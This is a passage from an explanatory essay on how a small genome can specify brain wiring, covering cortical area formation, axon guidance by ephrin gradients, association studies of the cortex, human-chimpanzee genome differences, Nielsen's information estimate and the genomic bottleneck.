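Other experiments show that thalamic fibres do affect the cortical areas. *Combined somatic mutation and transcriptome analysis reveals region-specific differences in clonal architecture* reports that in macaques, removing the visual input from the thalamus before birth makes the primary visual cortex smaller and shifts its boundary. *Mapping arealisation of the visual cortex of non-primate species* describes the now common view that genetic programs within the cortex first lay out the areas and thalamic fibres later refine their borders.

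Qian and colleagues tested how far this holds in humans. They divided the excitatory neurons that had finished migrating into 49 subtypes, and 22 of these became gradually more common towards the front or the back of the cortex. They attribute these gradients to patterning in the progenitors, as the protomap hypothesis predicts.

They also found one sharp border, between the primary visual cortex (V1), where visual signals from the thalamus first arrive, and its neighbour V2. The difference between the two areas was modest at week 18, but by week 20 each had its own neuron subtypes, and most of the genes that differed between them changed in expression within one or two millimetres. They could detect the border in neurons that had finished migrating, but not in the progenitors and migrating neurons below. They concluded that V1 neurons acquire their distinct identity after they finish migrating,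 which fits the protocortex hypothesis.

The study supports a combination of the two hypotheses, although its evidence for a protomap is less direct. The gradients were clear in settled neurons, but progenitor subtypes showed no discernible preference for any area. Progenitors may still have differed in genes outside the panel or at an earlier age. The cause of the V1 border is also uncertain. Thalamic fibres reach the human cortex by weeks 12 to 14, early enough to form the border, and disrupting visual input in rodents blurs the same border. But Qian and colleagues observed tissue at fixed ages and could not remove the fibres to see whether the border would form without them. It is also uncertain exactly which week the border appears, because the study had ten individuals spread over seven time points.

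### How axons travel

A growing axon has a growth cone at its tip, a mobile structure with receptors for molecules in its surroundings. Some of these molecules attract the growth cone and others repel it. At certain points on the route, it changes its receptors and begins to respond to a different signal, so the axon covers a long route in short stages.

A thalamic axon in a mouse passes through several such stages. A protein called Netrin1 attracts it towards the cortex. Cells that have migrated into its path form a corridor, and the Neuregulin1 on their surfaces lets the axon pass. The axon reaches the subplate, a temporary layer beneath the developing cortex, on about day 15 after conception. It waits there for a few days, forming temporary synapses, then grows upwards shortly before birth and stops in layer 4.

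According to the "handshake hypothesis", thalamic axons find part of their route by meeting axons growing out from the cortex and following them back. In support of this, removing certain genes that are active in the cortex can disrupt thalamic axons long before they reach it. But one of those genes, *Pax6*, is also active near the thalamus. When researchers deleted it only in the cortex, the thalamic axons still arrived in their normal arrangement, so the *Pax6* results provide little support for the hypothesis.

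The arrangement survives some severe disturbances. In the reeler mouse, a mutant whose cortical layers form in reverse order, thalamic axons still mostly connect to the correct area and keep their order within it. Axon guidance therefore cannot depend on every cell being in its expected place.

### A map from two gradients and one rule

The best-studied case of ordered wiring is the connection from the retina, at the back of the eye, to the superior colliculus, a visual centre in the midbrain. Neighbouring cells in the retina connect to neighbouring places in the colliculus, so the colliculus contains a map of the visual field. The neurobiologist Roger Sperry cut the optic nerves of fish and amphibians and found that the axons grew back to roughly the right places. *Rules for Shaping Neural Connections in the Developing Brain* notes that they did so even after he had rotated the eye, which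 meant the map gave the animal false information about its surroundings. Sperry proposed that the cells carry chemical labels.

Two families of proteins help guide axons from the mouse retina to the colliculus. Cells in the retina carry EphA receptors, at levels that rise from the side nearest the nose to the side nearest the temple. Cells in the colliculus carry ephrin-A proteins, at levels that rise from front to back. *A stochastic model for retinocollicular map development* explains that ephrin-A repels axons with EphA receptors, so these opposite gradients can put the axons in order.

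A toy version with four axons shows how. Give the axons receptor levels of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and give four sites in the colliculus, from front to back, ephrin levels of 1, 2, 3 and 4. The repulsion on an axon is its receptor level times the ephrin level at its site. Each site holds one axon, and neighbouring axons swap places whenever this lowers their combined repulsion. Suppose they arrive in the order 2, 4, 1, 3:

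| Step | Site 1 | Site 2 | Site 3 | Site 4 | Total repulsion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 25 |
| Sites 1 and 2 swap | 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 23 |
| Sites 3 and 4 swap | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 21 |
| Sites 2 and 3 swap | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 20 |

The axons are now in order, and no further swap lowers the total repulsion. Any starting arrangement ends in this order, because a swap lowers the repulsion exactly when the axon further back has the higher receptor level.

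The same gradients and rule that guide four axons would also work for a million. Listing a target for each of the million would take about 20 bits per axon, enough to pick out one site in a million, or 2.5 megabytes in total. The gradients arrange the axons along only one direction, but a related pair of protein families, EphB and ephrin-B, forms gradients at right angles to them.

The toy version also correctly predicts the result of an experiment in which researchers engineered mice so that some retinal cells, scattered among normal ones, made an additional EphA receptor. In the toy version, this is like adding four axons with levels of 5 to 8 and four more sites. The new axons take the front half and push the original four into the back half, forming two complete maps, one behind the other. The normal axon with level 4, which used to have the front site, ends up near the middle.

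*Interactions between Guidance Cues and Neuronal Activity* reports that the mice did have two maps, and that normal axons from the temple side of the retina ended in the middle of the colliculus instead of at the front. If each axon grew to a fixed level of ephrin, the normal axons would still have ended at the front. An axon's position therefore depends on its receptor level relative to those of competing axons.

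Real mouse axons overshoot their targets, then grow side branches and lose the ones in the wrong places, rather than swapping places like this (*Quantitative assessment of computational models for retinotopic map formation*). Both families of protein are also present in both structures, which helps separate maps line up. The colliculus receives a second map from the visual cortex. *A molecular mechanism for the topographic alignment of convergent neural maps* describes mice with slightly too much of one ephrin-A in some retinal cells. The map from the cortex no longer lined up with the one from the retina, although the researchers had changed only the retina. Retinal axons apparently bring labels that the later-arriving cortical axons use.

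The cortex uses the same protein families. Ephrin-A5 forms gradients there, and thalamic axons carry receptors for it, so a similar mechanism helps order the sensory maps of the neocortex.

### Familial guidance

Two gradients can order the axons within one target, but the brain has very many targets, and axons need directions to reach them. Kerstjens, Michel and Douglas (2022), in *Constructive connectomics*, estimate that a plain list of a mouse brain's connections would take at least 10 terabytes, far more than the genome can hold. They propose that axons find their way with the help of the brain's family tree of cells, which they call familial guidance.

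The proposal assumes that when a cell divides, its two daughters have patterns of gene activity similar to their parent's and usually stay near each other. If *c*₁ is the parent's activity across all genes, the daughters have activities of *c*₁ + *δ*₂ and *c*₁ + *δ*₃, where each *δ* is a small change. The activity of any later cell is *c*₁ plus the sum of the changes along its line of descent. These changes tend to cancel out when averaged over many descendants, so the average activity of all the cells descended from one ancestor resembles that ancestor's. The brain would then consist of regions within regions, each with the chemical signature of the cell it grew from.

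An axon could navigate by these signatures. Its growth cone would first grow toward surroundings that match its own neuron, then toward those that match the neuron's parent, then the grandparent, and so on up the tree before going down another branch to a distant relative. The axon would branch wherever it could reach more than one next step. The gene network that produced the family tree already contains these states, so the genome would not need to store the route separately. In an idealised tree, thirty rounds of division produce more than a billion cells, and the path between any two has at most sixty steps.

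Kerstjens and colleagues looked for such signatures in an atlas of the mouse brain that records the activity of about 2,000 genes from embryo to adult. A program repeatedly split small blocks of brain tissue into groups using only gene activity, not location. The groups formed continuous regions nested inside one another. The pattern vanished when the researchers shuffled the data, and about 50 randomly chosen genes were enough to recover much of it.

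They then simulated axons that followed the proposed rule through the atlas. Some reached places about 10 millimetres away, and adding noise to the gene activity barely changed their paths. With shuffled data, the axons could not get past the first one or two blocks.

The results show that the mouse brain contains enough information for this kind of navigation, but there is much less evidence that axons use it. The researchers inferred the family tree from gene activity instead of tracing it, and each block contained many cells. Morphogen gradients also make nearby cells resemble one another, so nested regions could exist even if ancestry had little to do with them. The simulation tested only whether long-distance guidance was possible, not whether it could reproduce particular known connections. A direct test would check whether a real growth cone returns to the gene activity of its neuron's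 ancestors as it travels.

### Activity before the senses work

Molecular cues produce a fairly coarse map, and electrical activity sharpens it before the senses provide much input. In mouse embryos, waves of activity begin to cross the thalamus about 14 days after conception, without any outside stimulus. Similar waves cross the retina in the first week after birth, while the mouse's eyes are still closed.

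Waves are useful because they make neighbouring cells fire at nearly the same time. Synapses that are active together tend to grow stronger, while others weaken and disappear. Axons from neighbouring retinal cells therefore tend to keep their connections to the same target neurons, and stray branches lose theirs. The genome specifies the ion channels that make the waves possible and the rules by which synapses change, but the information about which cells are neighbours comes from the physical layout of the retina.

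When researchers block the channels that neurons need to fire, axons from the thalamus grow to abnormal targets. More frequent waves of neural activity in one part of the thalamus enlarge the matching area of the cortex, partly by changing the expression of *Rorb*, a gene that affects how much the axons branch. The waves also help form the map of the body in the touch area of the cortex. In mice, touch already produces a response there by embryonic day 18, shortly before birth.

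Arcaro and Livingstone (2024) report in *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology* that newborn macaques already have maps of the visual field throughout the visual system. They suggest that the areas beyond the primary visual cortex form by repetition, with each area passing a mirror image of its map to the next. A single rule could then produce a series of areas without a separate plan for each.

Experience then determines much of what these areas respond to. When Arcaro and Livingstone's group raised macaques for a year without letting them see a face, the monkeys developed patches of cortex specialised for hands and bodies in the usual places, but none for faces. The maps also depend fairly little on where their input comes from, since the auditory cortex can process visual signals if researchers reroute them there.

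### Chance

Two brains with the same genes and similar surroundings still develop differently. De Domenico (2025) argues in *Decoding the Architecture of Living Systems* that chance affects how a genome builds connections. For example, the numbers of signalling and adhesion molecules in a growth cone vary, and so does the way cells edit RNA. Such a small difference can send a branch to one neuron instead of its neighbour.

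Fruit flies offer the clearest example, because researchers can breed flies that are almost genetically identical. *What makes each of us unique?* describes a study of one group of neurons in the fly's visual system. The group had anywhere from 22 to 68 neurons, each of which connects to one of two regions, partly at random. Flies whose wiring differed most between the left and right sides oriented towards an object differently from the others. Each fly's behaviour was stable over time, but its offspring did not inherit it.

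The same randomness appears within a single animal. *The Interscutularis Muscle Connectome* compared the motor neurons that control a small muscle in mice. Matching neurons on the left and right sides of one mouse differed in their branching as much as those from two separate mice, although the two sides had the same genes and nearly the same environment.

Chance affects weak connections more than strong ones. *Whole-brain annotation and multi-connectome cell typing of Drosophila* compared maps of fly brains and found that more than half of the connections between pairs of neurons did not recur reliably from one brain hemisphere to another. Most of these were weak. The strong, reliable connections made up 7 to 16 percent of the total but contained 50 to 70 percent of the synapses. A genome that specified only the strong connections would therefore account for a much larger share of the fly's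 synapses than of its connections.

Nobody has a comparable wiring diagram of a whole human brain, but scans of identical twins show how much the shape of the cortex can vary. *Feature-specific environmental contributions to human cortical architecture revealed by twin brainprints* (Walhovd, Bråthen and colleagues, 2026) summarised each person's cortex in 272 measurements of area, thickness, volume and curvature. The closest match among the other 209 people was the person's twin for 84 percent of identical twins and 13 percent of fraternal twins. Two scans of the same person always matched each other best, so identical twins are similar but distinguishable.

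Some of the difference between identical twins' brains comes from conditions in the womb. Twins with a larger gap in birth weight had less similar brains (a correlation of −0.57), mostly because their surface areas differed. Twin studies can therefore show that factors other than genes determine much of the cortex's shape, but they cannot separate chance from environment as well as the fly studies can.

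Genes most strongly influence the cortex's overall form. Heritability is the share of the variation among people that genetic differences account for. *The individuality of shape asymmetries of the human cerebral cortex* found heritabilities of 0.52 to 0.69 for the broadest features of each half of the cortex, which are about 170 millimetres across and too large to include individual folds, but below 0.3 for finer features. Measurement error probably explains some of this difference, since small features are harder to measure reliably. But other work on folding also suggests that genes influence finer features less. In *Motifs of brain cortical folding from birth to adulthood*, Guo, Suliman and colleagues (2026) found heritabilities of 0.33 to 0.50 for common folding patterns. They describe the first folds, which appear around week 20, as largely genetic and much the same in everyone, while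 later and smaller folds depend more on mechanical forces and conditions in the womb. Only some people have one of these later folds, the paracingulate sulcus, and *Variations of cingulate sulcal organization and link with cognitive performance* found no significant genetic effect on whether a person has it.

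## What differences between people and between species show

Twin studies can estimate how much genes contribute to the shape of the cortex, but they cannot identify the DNA responsible. Researchers look for that DNA by comparing the genomes of thousands of people, and they compare the human genome with those of other species to find what sets humans apart. Both methods detect only DNA that varies, so neither directly measures how much DNA the brain's innate design requires.

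### How an association study works

A genome-wide association study tests whether people with a certain DNA letter at a certain position tend to differ in some trait from people without it. For example, some copies of the genome might have a G at a position where others have an A. Each person has two copies, so they have zero, one or two Gs. Researchers fit a straight line to the trait against the number of Gs, usually after adjusting for age, sex and ancestry. If each G is associated with two more square centimetres of cortex, the line has a slope of two. They then repeat the test at millions of other positions.

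A million independent tests at the usual 5 percent threshold would produce about 50,000 false positives by chance. Researchers therefore divide the threshold by a million, to 5 × 10⁻⁸, and accept an association only if chance would produce one that strong less than once in 20 million tests.

An association identifies a locus, or stretch of DNA, rather than a single letter. People tend to inherit neighbouring variants together, so a variant that does nothing can show the same association as a neighbour that affects the cortex.

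### Loci for the area and thickness of the cortex

Grasby, Jahanshad and colleagues in the ENIGMA consortium combined brain scans and DNA from 51,665 people, about 94 percent of European descent, in *The genetic architecture of the human cerebral cortex* (2020). They took 70 measures, the surface area and average thickness of the whole cortex and of 34 regions. Because some of these overlap, they treated them as 60 independent traits and made the significance threshold 60 times stricter. Of the 199 loci that passed, 187 were associated with surface area and 12 with thickness. All but 14 were associated with a single region rather than the whole cortex.

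Genetic variants associated with the total surface area of the cortex cluster in regulatory DNA active in fetal progenitor cells, while those associated with thickness cluster in regulatory DNA active in the adult brain. This fits the radial unit hypothesis, in which the cortex's area depends on the number of progenitors and its thickness on how many times those cells divide to produce neurons. Variants associated with the area of particular regions tend to lie near genes involved in Wnt signalling, which helps pattern the embryonic cortex.

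Common variants together explained 34 percent of the variation in total cortical area and 26 percent of the variation in average thickness. Twin studies gave much higher heritabilities of 91 and 64 percent. Rare variants probably explain part of the gap, although twin studies can also overestimate heritability. When Grasby and colleagues used their results to predict the cortex of 5,095 other people from DNA, they explained only 2 to 3 percent of the variation. Prediction requires an accurate estimate of each variant's effect, and most effects are tiny, whereas the 34 percent is a statistical total that can be calculated without knowing which variants matter. Even the loci that ENIGMA detected each account for only 0.1 to 1 percent of the variation, according to *ENIGMA and global neuroscience*.

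Warrier, Stauffer and colleagues (2023), in *Genetic insights into human cortical organization and development*, found many more loci in fewer people. They studied 36,843 people and took 13 measures, including folding and the diffusion of water through tissue, for the whole cortex and for 180 regions. Their 2,347 separate association studies produced 4,349 loci, an average of fewer than two each. Many of these are the same stretch of DNA counted under several measures. For the 13 whole-cortex measures, they found 89 loci but only 75 independent variants, and other studies had already linked 64 of those variants to some feature of brain scans.

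Data quality matters as well as sample size. At the conventional threshold, Warrier and colleagues found 50 loci for total area and 31 for average thickness, compared with 19 and 3 in the ENIGMA data. They attribute the increase to more uniform scanning and DNA analysis.

Larger samples have raised the count further. *Discovery of genomic loci of the human cerebral cortex* (2022) reported 440 loci, which rose to 800 when data from 39,898 adults and 9,136 children were pooled. Liu, Xu and colleagues analysed 80,384 people and found more than 2,000 associations between a variant and a measure (*Genetic associations with cortical thickness and surface area*). The UK Biobank, which supplies much of the data for such work, has now scanned 100,000 volunteers (*Translating genome-wide association studies at multiple scales*), so the count will probably keep rising. The count depends on how many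 people and measures a study includes, and is not the number of DNA positions that build a cortex.

### Testing the variants in cells

Most of these variants lie outside protein-coding DNA, where it is hard to tell from the sequence alone which ones have an effect. Matoba, McAfee and colleagues (2025), in *Massively parallel assessment of gene regulatory activity*, tested 9,092 variants from the ENIGMA loci directly. They synthesised a 150-letter stretch of DNA around each variant, once with each version of the variant. They inserted each stretch into a small ring of DNA, next to a weak promoter and a gene carrying a random 20-letter barcode, and put the rings into human neural progenitor cells. If a stretch acts as an enhancer, the cell makes more RNA with its barcode. The team divided the amount of barcode RNA by that of barcode DNA and compared this ratio with the ratio for scrambled sequences.

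Of the 17,837 stretches with usable data, 988 (5.5 percent) were active. The total rose to 1,258 when the team included cells in which they had switched on Wnt signalling. Few stretches were active, but 70 percent of the loci contained at least one, even without the Wnt signal. This pattern is expected if each locus contains a few variants that affect gene activity and many neighbours that do not.

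For 386 variants, 58 percent of those the team could test, the two versions differed in activity. A variant can affect one region of the cortex more than another even though every cell carries it. If it changes the site where a transcription factor attaches, its effect should be largest where that factor is abundant. For seven variants, the effect on cortical area or thickness did follow the level of the matching factor across regions of the fetal brain.

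The 5.5 percent does not estimate how much noncoding DNA has a function, because the stretches came from loci already associated with the cortex and the experiment covered one type of cell over a few days. A stretch that was inactive there might be an enhancer in another cell type or at another age. The method can also exaggerate activity. More than half of the active stretches overlapped short repeats, mainly of the Alu family, compared with 12 percent of the inactive ones. Cells normally silence many Alu sequences by packing the DNA tightly, which may not happen in a small ring of DNA. Some of the activity is probably real, because the active stretches more often matched places where progenitor cells make enhancer RNA from their own DNA.

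### Why heritability does not count bits

Heritability is the share of variation in a trait that is due to genetic differences between people, so a gene that is identical in everyone adds nothing to it, even if the cortex could not form without that gene.

In a hypothetical species with one copy of each gene, the cortex needs 1,000 genes. Every animal has the same version of 999 of them. The last gene has two versions, each carried by half the population, and one produces 20 square centimetres more cortex than the other. This gene therefore moves each animal's cortical area 10 square centimetres above or below the average, which gives a variance of 10², or 100. If differences in nutrition add another 100 to the variance, heritability is 100/(100 + 100), or 50 percent.

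If the version that adds area spreads to the whole population, heritability falls to zero. If the two versions remain but every animal gets the same food, heritability rises to 100 percent. The cortex needs 1,000 genes in every case. The 91 percent heritability of cortical area therefore does not mean that DNA contains 91 percent of the information in a cortex, or that the genetic instructions are long.

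Almost no DNA letter is the same in everyone. Song, Greenberg and colleagues (2026) point out in *Genomic approaches for understanding the evolution of the human brain* that each person has about 50 new mutations. With almost 8 billion people and 3 billion positions, an average position has mutated in more than 100 people in the current generation alone. But a change in a hundred people out of 8 billion adds almost nothing to the variation in the population.

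Natural selection also tends to keep damaging changes rare. Warrier and colleagues found signs of this for most of their measures of the size and folding of the cortex. An essential gene may therefore appear in an association study only through a mild variant in its regulatory DNA, or not appear at all. The association reflects the effect of that variant, which can be tiny even if losing the gene would be fatal.

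### Genes and regulatory DNA that changed in humans

Comparing species can reveal changes that all humans share. Protein-coding sequences are 99 percent identical in humans and chimpanzees, but humans have about 100 duplicated genes that other apes lack. A duplicate can change without much harm because the original gene continues to do its job. According to Song and colleagues, about ten of the duplicates are active, are present in every human genome examined so far, and have no common variants that would cut their protein short.

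Several of these genes affect the brain. ARHGAP11B and NOTCH2NL influence neuron production and may have helped enlarge the human brain. SRGAP2B and SRGAP2C affect how dendrites form and mature, and may contribute to the slow development of human neurons, which continues into a person's twenties.

Most of the changes that natural selection favoured are probably in regulatory DNA. Studies of several vertebrates suggest that more than 80 percent of such changes are noncoding, perhaps because a regulatory change can affect one tissue at one time, whereas a changed protein is different everywhere the body uses it. To find candidates, researchers look for human accelerated regions, stretches of DNA that stayed nearly the same in other mammals but changed quickly in humans. Early searches found 3,171, and two more recent ones found 1,674 and 312. The totals differ because the searches used different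 species and definitions of conservation and acceleration.

One accelerated region, HARE5, regulates FZD8, a gene in the Wnt pathway. Researchers put the human version of HARE5 into mice, and swapped the human and chimpanzee versions in cells from the two species. The human version increased progenitor cells' capacity to produce neurons, so it probably contributed to the size of the human brain. Few other accelerated regions have such good evidence. When researchers deleted 409 of them from neural stem cells, only 15 of the deletions affected how the cells multiplied. Some of the other regions may do something else, or have a backup that hides the effect of losing them.

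Searches for accelerated regions miss new functions in DNA that did nothing important before. Luo, Mangan and colleagues (2025), in *Intraspecific sequence variation and complete genomes*, therefore looked for the fastest change anywhere in the genome, whether or not other mammals had conserved it. They found 1,596 regions, which cover about 1.7 million base pairs, or 0.05 percent of the genome. At two bits per base pair, they would take up about 425 kilobytes. High mutation rates explain some of the fast change, but the regions changed more than those rates predict, which suggests that natural selection favoured some of the changes. Several of the regions acted as enhancers in developing brain cells.

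### A scaled-up primate cortex

Size accounts for much of what distinguishes the human cortex. The 2009 count of 86 billion neurons in the human brain was about what would be expected for a primate brain that large, and the cortex's share of them is no larger than in other primates. The cell types are also mostly old in evolutionary terms. Song and colleagues report that most types in the human brain also exist in mice, in largely similar proportions, and that only a few seem specific to primates.

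The human brain is roughly three times the size of a chimpanzee's, but this difference could take very little new information to specify. If each extra round of division doubled the number of progenitors, fewer than two extra rounds would be enough to triple it. Similarly, changing the 1 to a 3 in the instruction AC*10 from the earlier example makes the output three times as long.

Cell counts do not show how much the wiring has changed. Mice also have most of the same cell types, so shared cell types cannot show that size is the only important difference between two brains. Thousands of genes are more or less active in particular human brain cells than in the same cells of other primates, including genes that help to assemble synapses. Song and colleagues expect most of these differences to have little or no effect, but some may change the connections between neurons. *Discovery of genomic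 loci of the human cerebral cortex* also found an unusually strong link between human-specific DNA and the genetics of the lower frontal cortex, which includes an area important for speech. This link would not be expected if the whole brain had simply grown uniformly.

### Nielsen's estimate

In *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, Michael Nielsen used the difference between humans and chimpanzees to estimate how much genetic information lies behind human intelligence. He took the two genomes to differ at about 125 million of 3 billion base pairs and assumed, for the sake of argument, that half of the difference concerns the brain:

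125,000,000 base pairs × 2 bits = 250,000,000 bits

250,000,000 bits ÷ 2 = 125,000,000 bits, or about 16 megabytes

At about one bit per letter of English, this is as much information as 25 million words, or 30 copies of the King James Bible. Nielsen considered that small enough for a group of people to understand collectively. He would need about half a billion times as much for even a coarse description of the brain's connections.

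The figure of 125 million came from an incomplete chimpanzee genome. Nielsen wrote that scientists had sequenced the entire genome in 2007, but the first assembly dates from 2005 (*Current Progress in Evolutionary Comparative Genomics of Great Apes*) and had many gaps. The first comparison with the human genome found about 35 million single-letter differences and about 5 million insertions and deletions. The insertions and deletions involved some 90 million letters, which would bring the total to 125 million.

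Yoo, Rhie and colleagues (2025), in *Complete sequencing of ape genomes*, filled nearly all the gaps in the ape genomes. Earlier comparisons had mostly fitted lower-quality ape sequences onto the human genome, which biased the results. The new chimpanzee genome has 3.14 billion base pairs, slightly more than the human one. In *The "1 Percent" Deception*, an article in an advocacy magazine, Salvo concludes from the new data that 12.5 to 13.3 percent of the two genomes cannot be aligned with each other. That would be about 400 million base pairs, more than three times Nielsen's total.

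The complete genomes show that Nielsen's count of differing letters was too low, but they hardly change the case for a small difference in design. The magazine treats them as evidence that humans and chimpanzees are much less alike than biologists have claimed. However, earlier comparisons left out the most repetitive and changeable part of the genome. Two species can have different numbers of copies of the same repeat, so the extra copies have nothing to align with. A repeat takes few bits to describe however many copies there are, and the number of copies may make no difference to the brain.

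Two bits per differing letter is also too few, because a list of changes that turns a chimpanzee genome into a human one must also give their positions. With 35 million single-letter differences, about one position in 86 differs. Even an efficient list needs about eight bits for each position and 1.6 bits to choose among the three other letters. The total is about 330 million bits, more than Nielsen allowed for all the differences together.

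Other corrections reduce the estimate much further. About half of the changes happened in the chimpanzee lineage, so they are not new in humans, and most of the rest probably do nothing. If a tenth of the single-letter changes in the human lineage fall in functional DNA, that leaves about 1.75 million changes. A tenth is generous, because functional DNA changes more slowly than the rest. Listing these changes would take about 14 bits each, or 3 megabytes in total. This estimate is rough because it omits insertions, deletions and duplicated genes, but it covers the whole body and is still less than a fifth of Nielsen's figure for the brain.

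Nielsen admitted that nobody knows what share of the difference concerns the brain. He used half, which could be too low by at most a factor of two but too high by much more. Accelerated regions tend to lie near genes involved in neural development, but also near variants that affect the skeletal proportions involved in walking upright, so the brain was not the only part of the body that changed. If the 3 megabytes are distributed among organs as genes are, the brain's part would be about 0.3 megabytes counting only genes with elevated expression there, or 2.3 megabytes counting every gene expressed there. Recent changes may well be distributed among organs differently.

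### How much new design humans needed

The human and chimpanzee lineages split about 7 million years ago, according to *The complete sequence and comparative analysis of ape sex chromosomes*. That is a short time for a new kind of brain to evolve. Together with the conserved cell types and the expected number of neurons, this makes it plausible that human intelligence came mainly from an ape brain growing larger and maturing for longer.

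The number of genetic changes is a poor guide to how much they altered the way the brain works, because a few letters of DNA can matter more than millions of others. Even the limit of 3 megabytes leaves room for a great deal of new design, since on Nielsen's scale it would fill almost six King James Bibles. The true amount could be far below that limit or fairly close to it, as researchers have tied only a handful of noncoding changes to a definite effect on the body or brain.

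Nielsen also acknowledged that the calculation leaves out everything humans share with chimpanzees. He guessed that the most interesting principles of human thought lie in the genetic difference between the two species. But if human brains are only a minor upgrade of chimpanzee brains, most of those principles are in the shared DNA, and the 125 million bits describe only the upgrade. Similarly, changing AC*10 to AC*30 replaces a single character, but that character produces nothing without the other four. A limit on the whole innate design must therefore be based on the functional part of the human genome, including the shared DNA, rather than only on the differences from the chimpanzee genome.

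## How a small genome can specify a large network

The human genome has between 30 and 80 megabytes of functional DNA, according to estimates based on evolutionary constraint, and this has to cover the innate design of the brain and the rest of the body. A full description of the wiring it helps to build would take millions of times more data. This mismatch is called the genomic bottleneck. A genome can get past it by storing rules that generate connections instead of a list of them, an approach called indirect encoding, or by leaving some wiring to chance and experience.

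### The arithmetic of the bottleneck

Some animals have no bottleneck. The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses, and worms of the same inbred strain have largely the same wiring. A table with a row and a column for each neuron, and a 1 or a 0 in each cell to show whether a connection exists, would take 302², or 91,204, bits. The worm's genome has about 100 million base pairs, so it can store about 200 million bits. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* that this is more than enough for the whole table, even with a few extra bits for the strength of each connection.

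The same table for the 10 billion or so neurons of the human cortex would have 10²⁰ entries. Nearly all of them would be zeros, so it is much shorter to list only the connections that exist. Zador estimates the length of such a list for the whole brain. Picking out one target among 10¹¹ neurons takes log₂ 10¹¹, or about 37 bits, and there are about 10¹⁴ connections:

10¹⁴ connections × 37 bits = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, or about 460 terabytes

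Zador's list of the brain's connections would take up about 600,000 times the genome's storage capacity of 6.2 billion bits. For the cortex alone, Shuvaev and colleagues estimate that the list needs at least 10¹⁵ bits, or 160,000 times that capacity. If only the 64 megabytes of constrained DNA count, Zador's list is about 7 million times too long.

A more efficient format would not shorten the list much. The order in which the list names a neuron's thousand targets does not matter, and a format that leaves out this order needs about 28 bits per connection instead of 37. No format can do much better unless the wiring has some regularity, because most possible wirings, like most strings of letters, have no short description.

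The bottleneck does not show how much of the wiring the genome has to determine. Even at just one bit per synapse, or 10¹⁴ bits in total, Nachev, Rees and Frackowiak (2019), in *Lost in translation*, find an "information chasm" between the genome and the brain's wiring. They conclude that the wiring starts out partly random and that learning then organises it differently in each person. As evidence that different wirings can do the same job, they cite a circuit of 30 neurons in the lobster's gut, which can produce the same rhythm with different settings in different animals. But learning cannot fully explain how some animals do complicated things with hardly any experience.

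### How much behaviour is inborn

Zador argues that most animal behaviour comes from the genome and not from a clever learning algorithm. A colt can walk within hours of birth, a squirrel can jump from tree to tree within months, and young spiders can hunt from the start. When he wrote in 2019, AI systems learned to recognise images mainly from labelled examples, and one had used more than 10 million. A child would have to ask a question every three seconds, day and night, for a year to get that many answers. Some AI researchers concluded that children must have a very powerful way of learning from unlabelled experience. Zador accepts that such an algorithm may exist, but it would not explain how a colt can walk after almost no experience.

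Natural selection favours inborn ability when learning would produce the same result later. Suppose one species is born with 98 percent of its adult ability, while another is born with 50 percent and needs a month to learn the rest. The first loses fewer young and can reproduce sooner. Learning is worthwhile when the environment changes too quickly for evolution to keep up. A fruit-eating animal can inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local ones are.

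If so much behaviour is inborn and the genome cannot list the wiring, the genome must contain compressed rules for building it. Zador suggests that the genome's limited size may be an advantage, because short rules are more likely to capture general patterns than the details of one situation. He notes that the marbled lungfish genome is more than 40 times as large as the human genome, so a larger human genome was possible. This is weak evidence, because most human DNA has no apparent function and the lungfish may not have any more instructions than humans do.

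Humans spend more time learning than perhaps any other animal, so what is true of spiders may not be true of people. Zador calls humans an "outlier" in this respect, but argues that innate structure also makes learning faster. For example, the language areas of the cortex may have inborn wiring that helps children learn the syntax and vocabulary of any language quickly.

This is plausible, but it differs from the claim about colts. A colt inherits a nearly complete ability to walk, while a child inherits at most a head start on language, and we can't infer from colts how large that head start is. Much of what the genome specifies about the human neocortex could be a way of learning rather than any particular behaviour.

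Zador advises AI researchers to look for good wiring rules and architectures as well as good weights. His main example is the convolutional neural network, in which each unit responds to a small patch of an image and many units share the same weights. The design was partly inspired by the visual cortex, and it works well because an object looks much the same wherever it appears in an image. He also recommends starting each new task from the solution to an earlier one. AI researchers already did this by reusing most or all of a trained network's weights. A genome passes on far less information, and Zador expects that information to be more general.

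### A rule in place of a table

A small example shows how a rule can save space. If each of 16 neurons may connect to any other or to itself, a direct table needs 16², or 256, weights. Instead, each neuron can have a label of four binary digits, where each digit can represent whether the neuron carries a certain molecular tag. A very small network then takes the labels of the sending and receiving neurons as input and outputs the weight of the connection between them.

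This small network has eight inputs, one for each digit of the two labels. If it has three middle units and one output unit, it needs 8 × 3 = 24 weights into the middle units, three weights from them to the output, and four thresholds, one per unit, for a total of 31 numbers. One of the middle units might become active only when the sender carries tag A and the receiver carries tag B. If half the neurons carry each tag, that unit alone affects 8 × 8 = 64 of the 256 weights.

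The saving grows quickly with the number of neurons, because each extra digit doubles the number of available labels:

| Neurons | Digits per label | Numbers in a direct table | Numbers in the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 | 256 | 31 |
| 1,024 | 10 | 1,048,576 | 67 |
| 1,048,576 | 20 | about 1.1 trillion | 127 |

Even 10 billion neurons would need labels of only 34 binary digits. But a rule with 67 numbers of 32 bits each can produce at most 2^2,144 different tables, while 1,024 neurons have 2^1,048,576 possible wirings even if each connection is either present or absent. The rule can produce only a tiny fraction of the possible wirings, and it is useful only if that fraction includes a wiring that performs the task.

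The count also leaves out how neurons get their labels, which a complete description of the wiring would have to include. A few lines of code can number the neurons in a simulation, but each neuron in a brain has to acquire its chemical identity during development, for example from morphogen gradients or from the cell it descends from.

### The bottleneck algorithm

Shuvaev and colleagues, including Zador, tested whether rules of this kind can produce useful networks. They used a small "genomic network" to generate the weights of a much larger network, here called the task network. In their first test, the task network classified handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard dataset. It had 784 inputs (one per pixel), 800 units in the middle layer and ten outputs, with 636,010 parameters (weights and thresholds) in total.

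Every unit had a ten-digit label. For a pixel, five digits gave its horizontal position and five its vertical position. The middle units were simply numbered in binary, and each output unit had a label with a single 1 in it. One genomic network generated the weights between the pixels and the middle units, another generated those between the middle units and the outputs, and a third generated thresholds. The team then repeated the following steps 500 times:

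1. Train the task network on 10,000 images, starting from random weights in the first round.
2. Train the genomic networks to predict the resulting weights from the labels.
3. Use the genomic networks to generate a complete new set of weights.
4. Start the next round from the generated weights.

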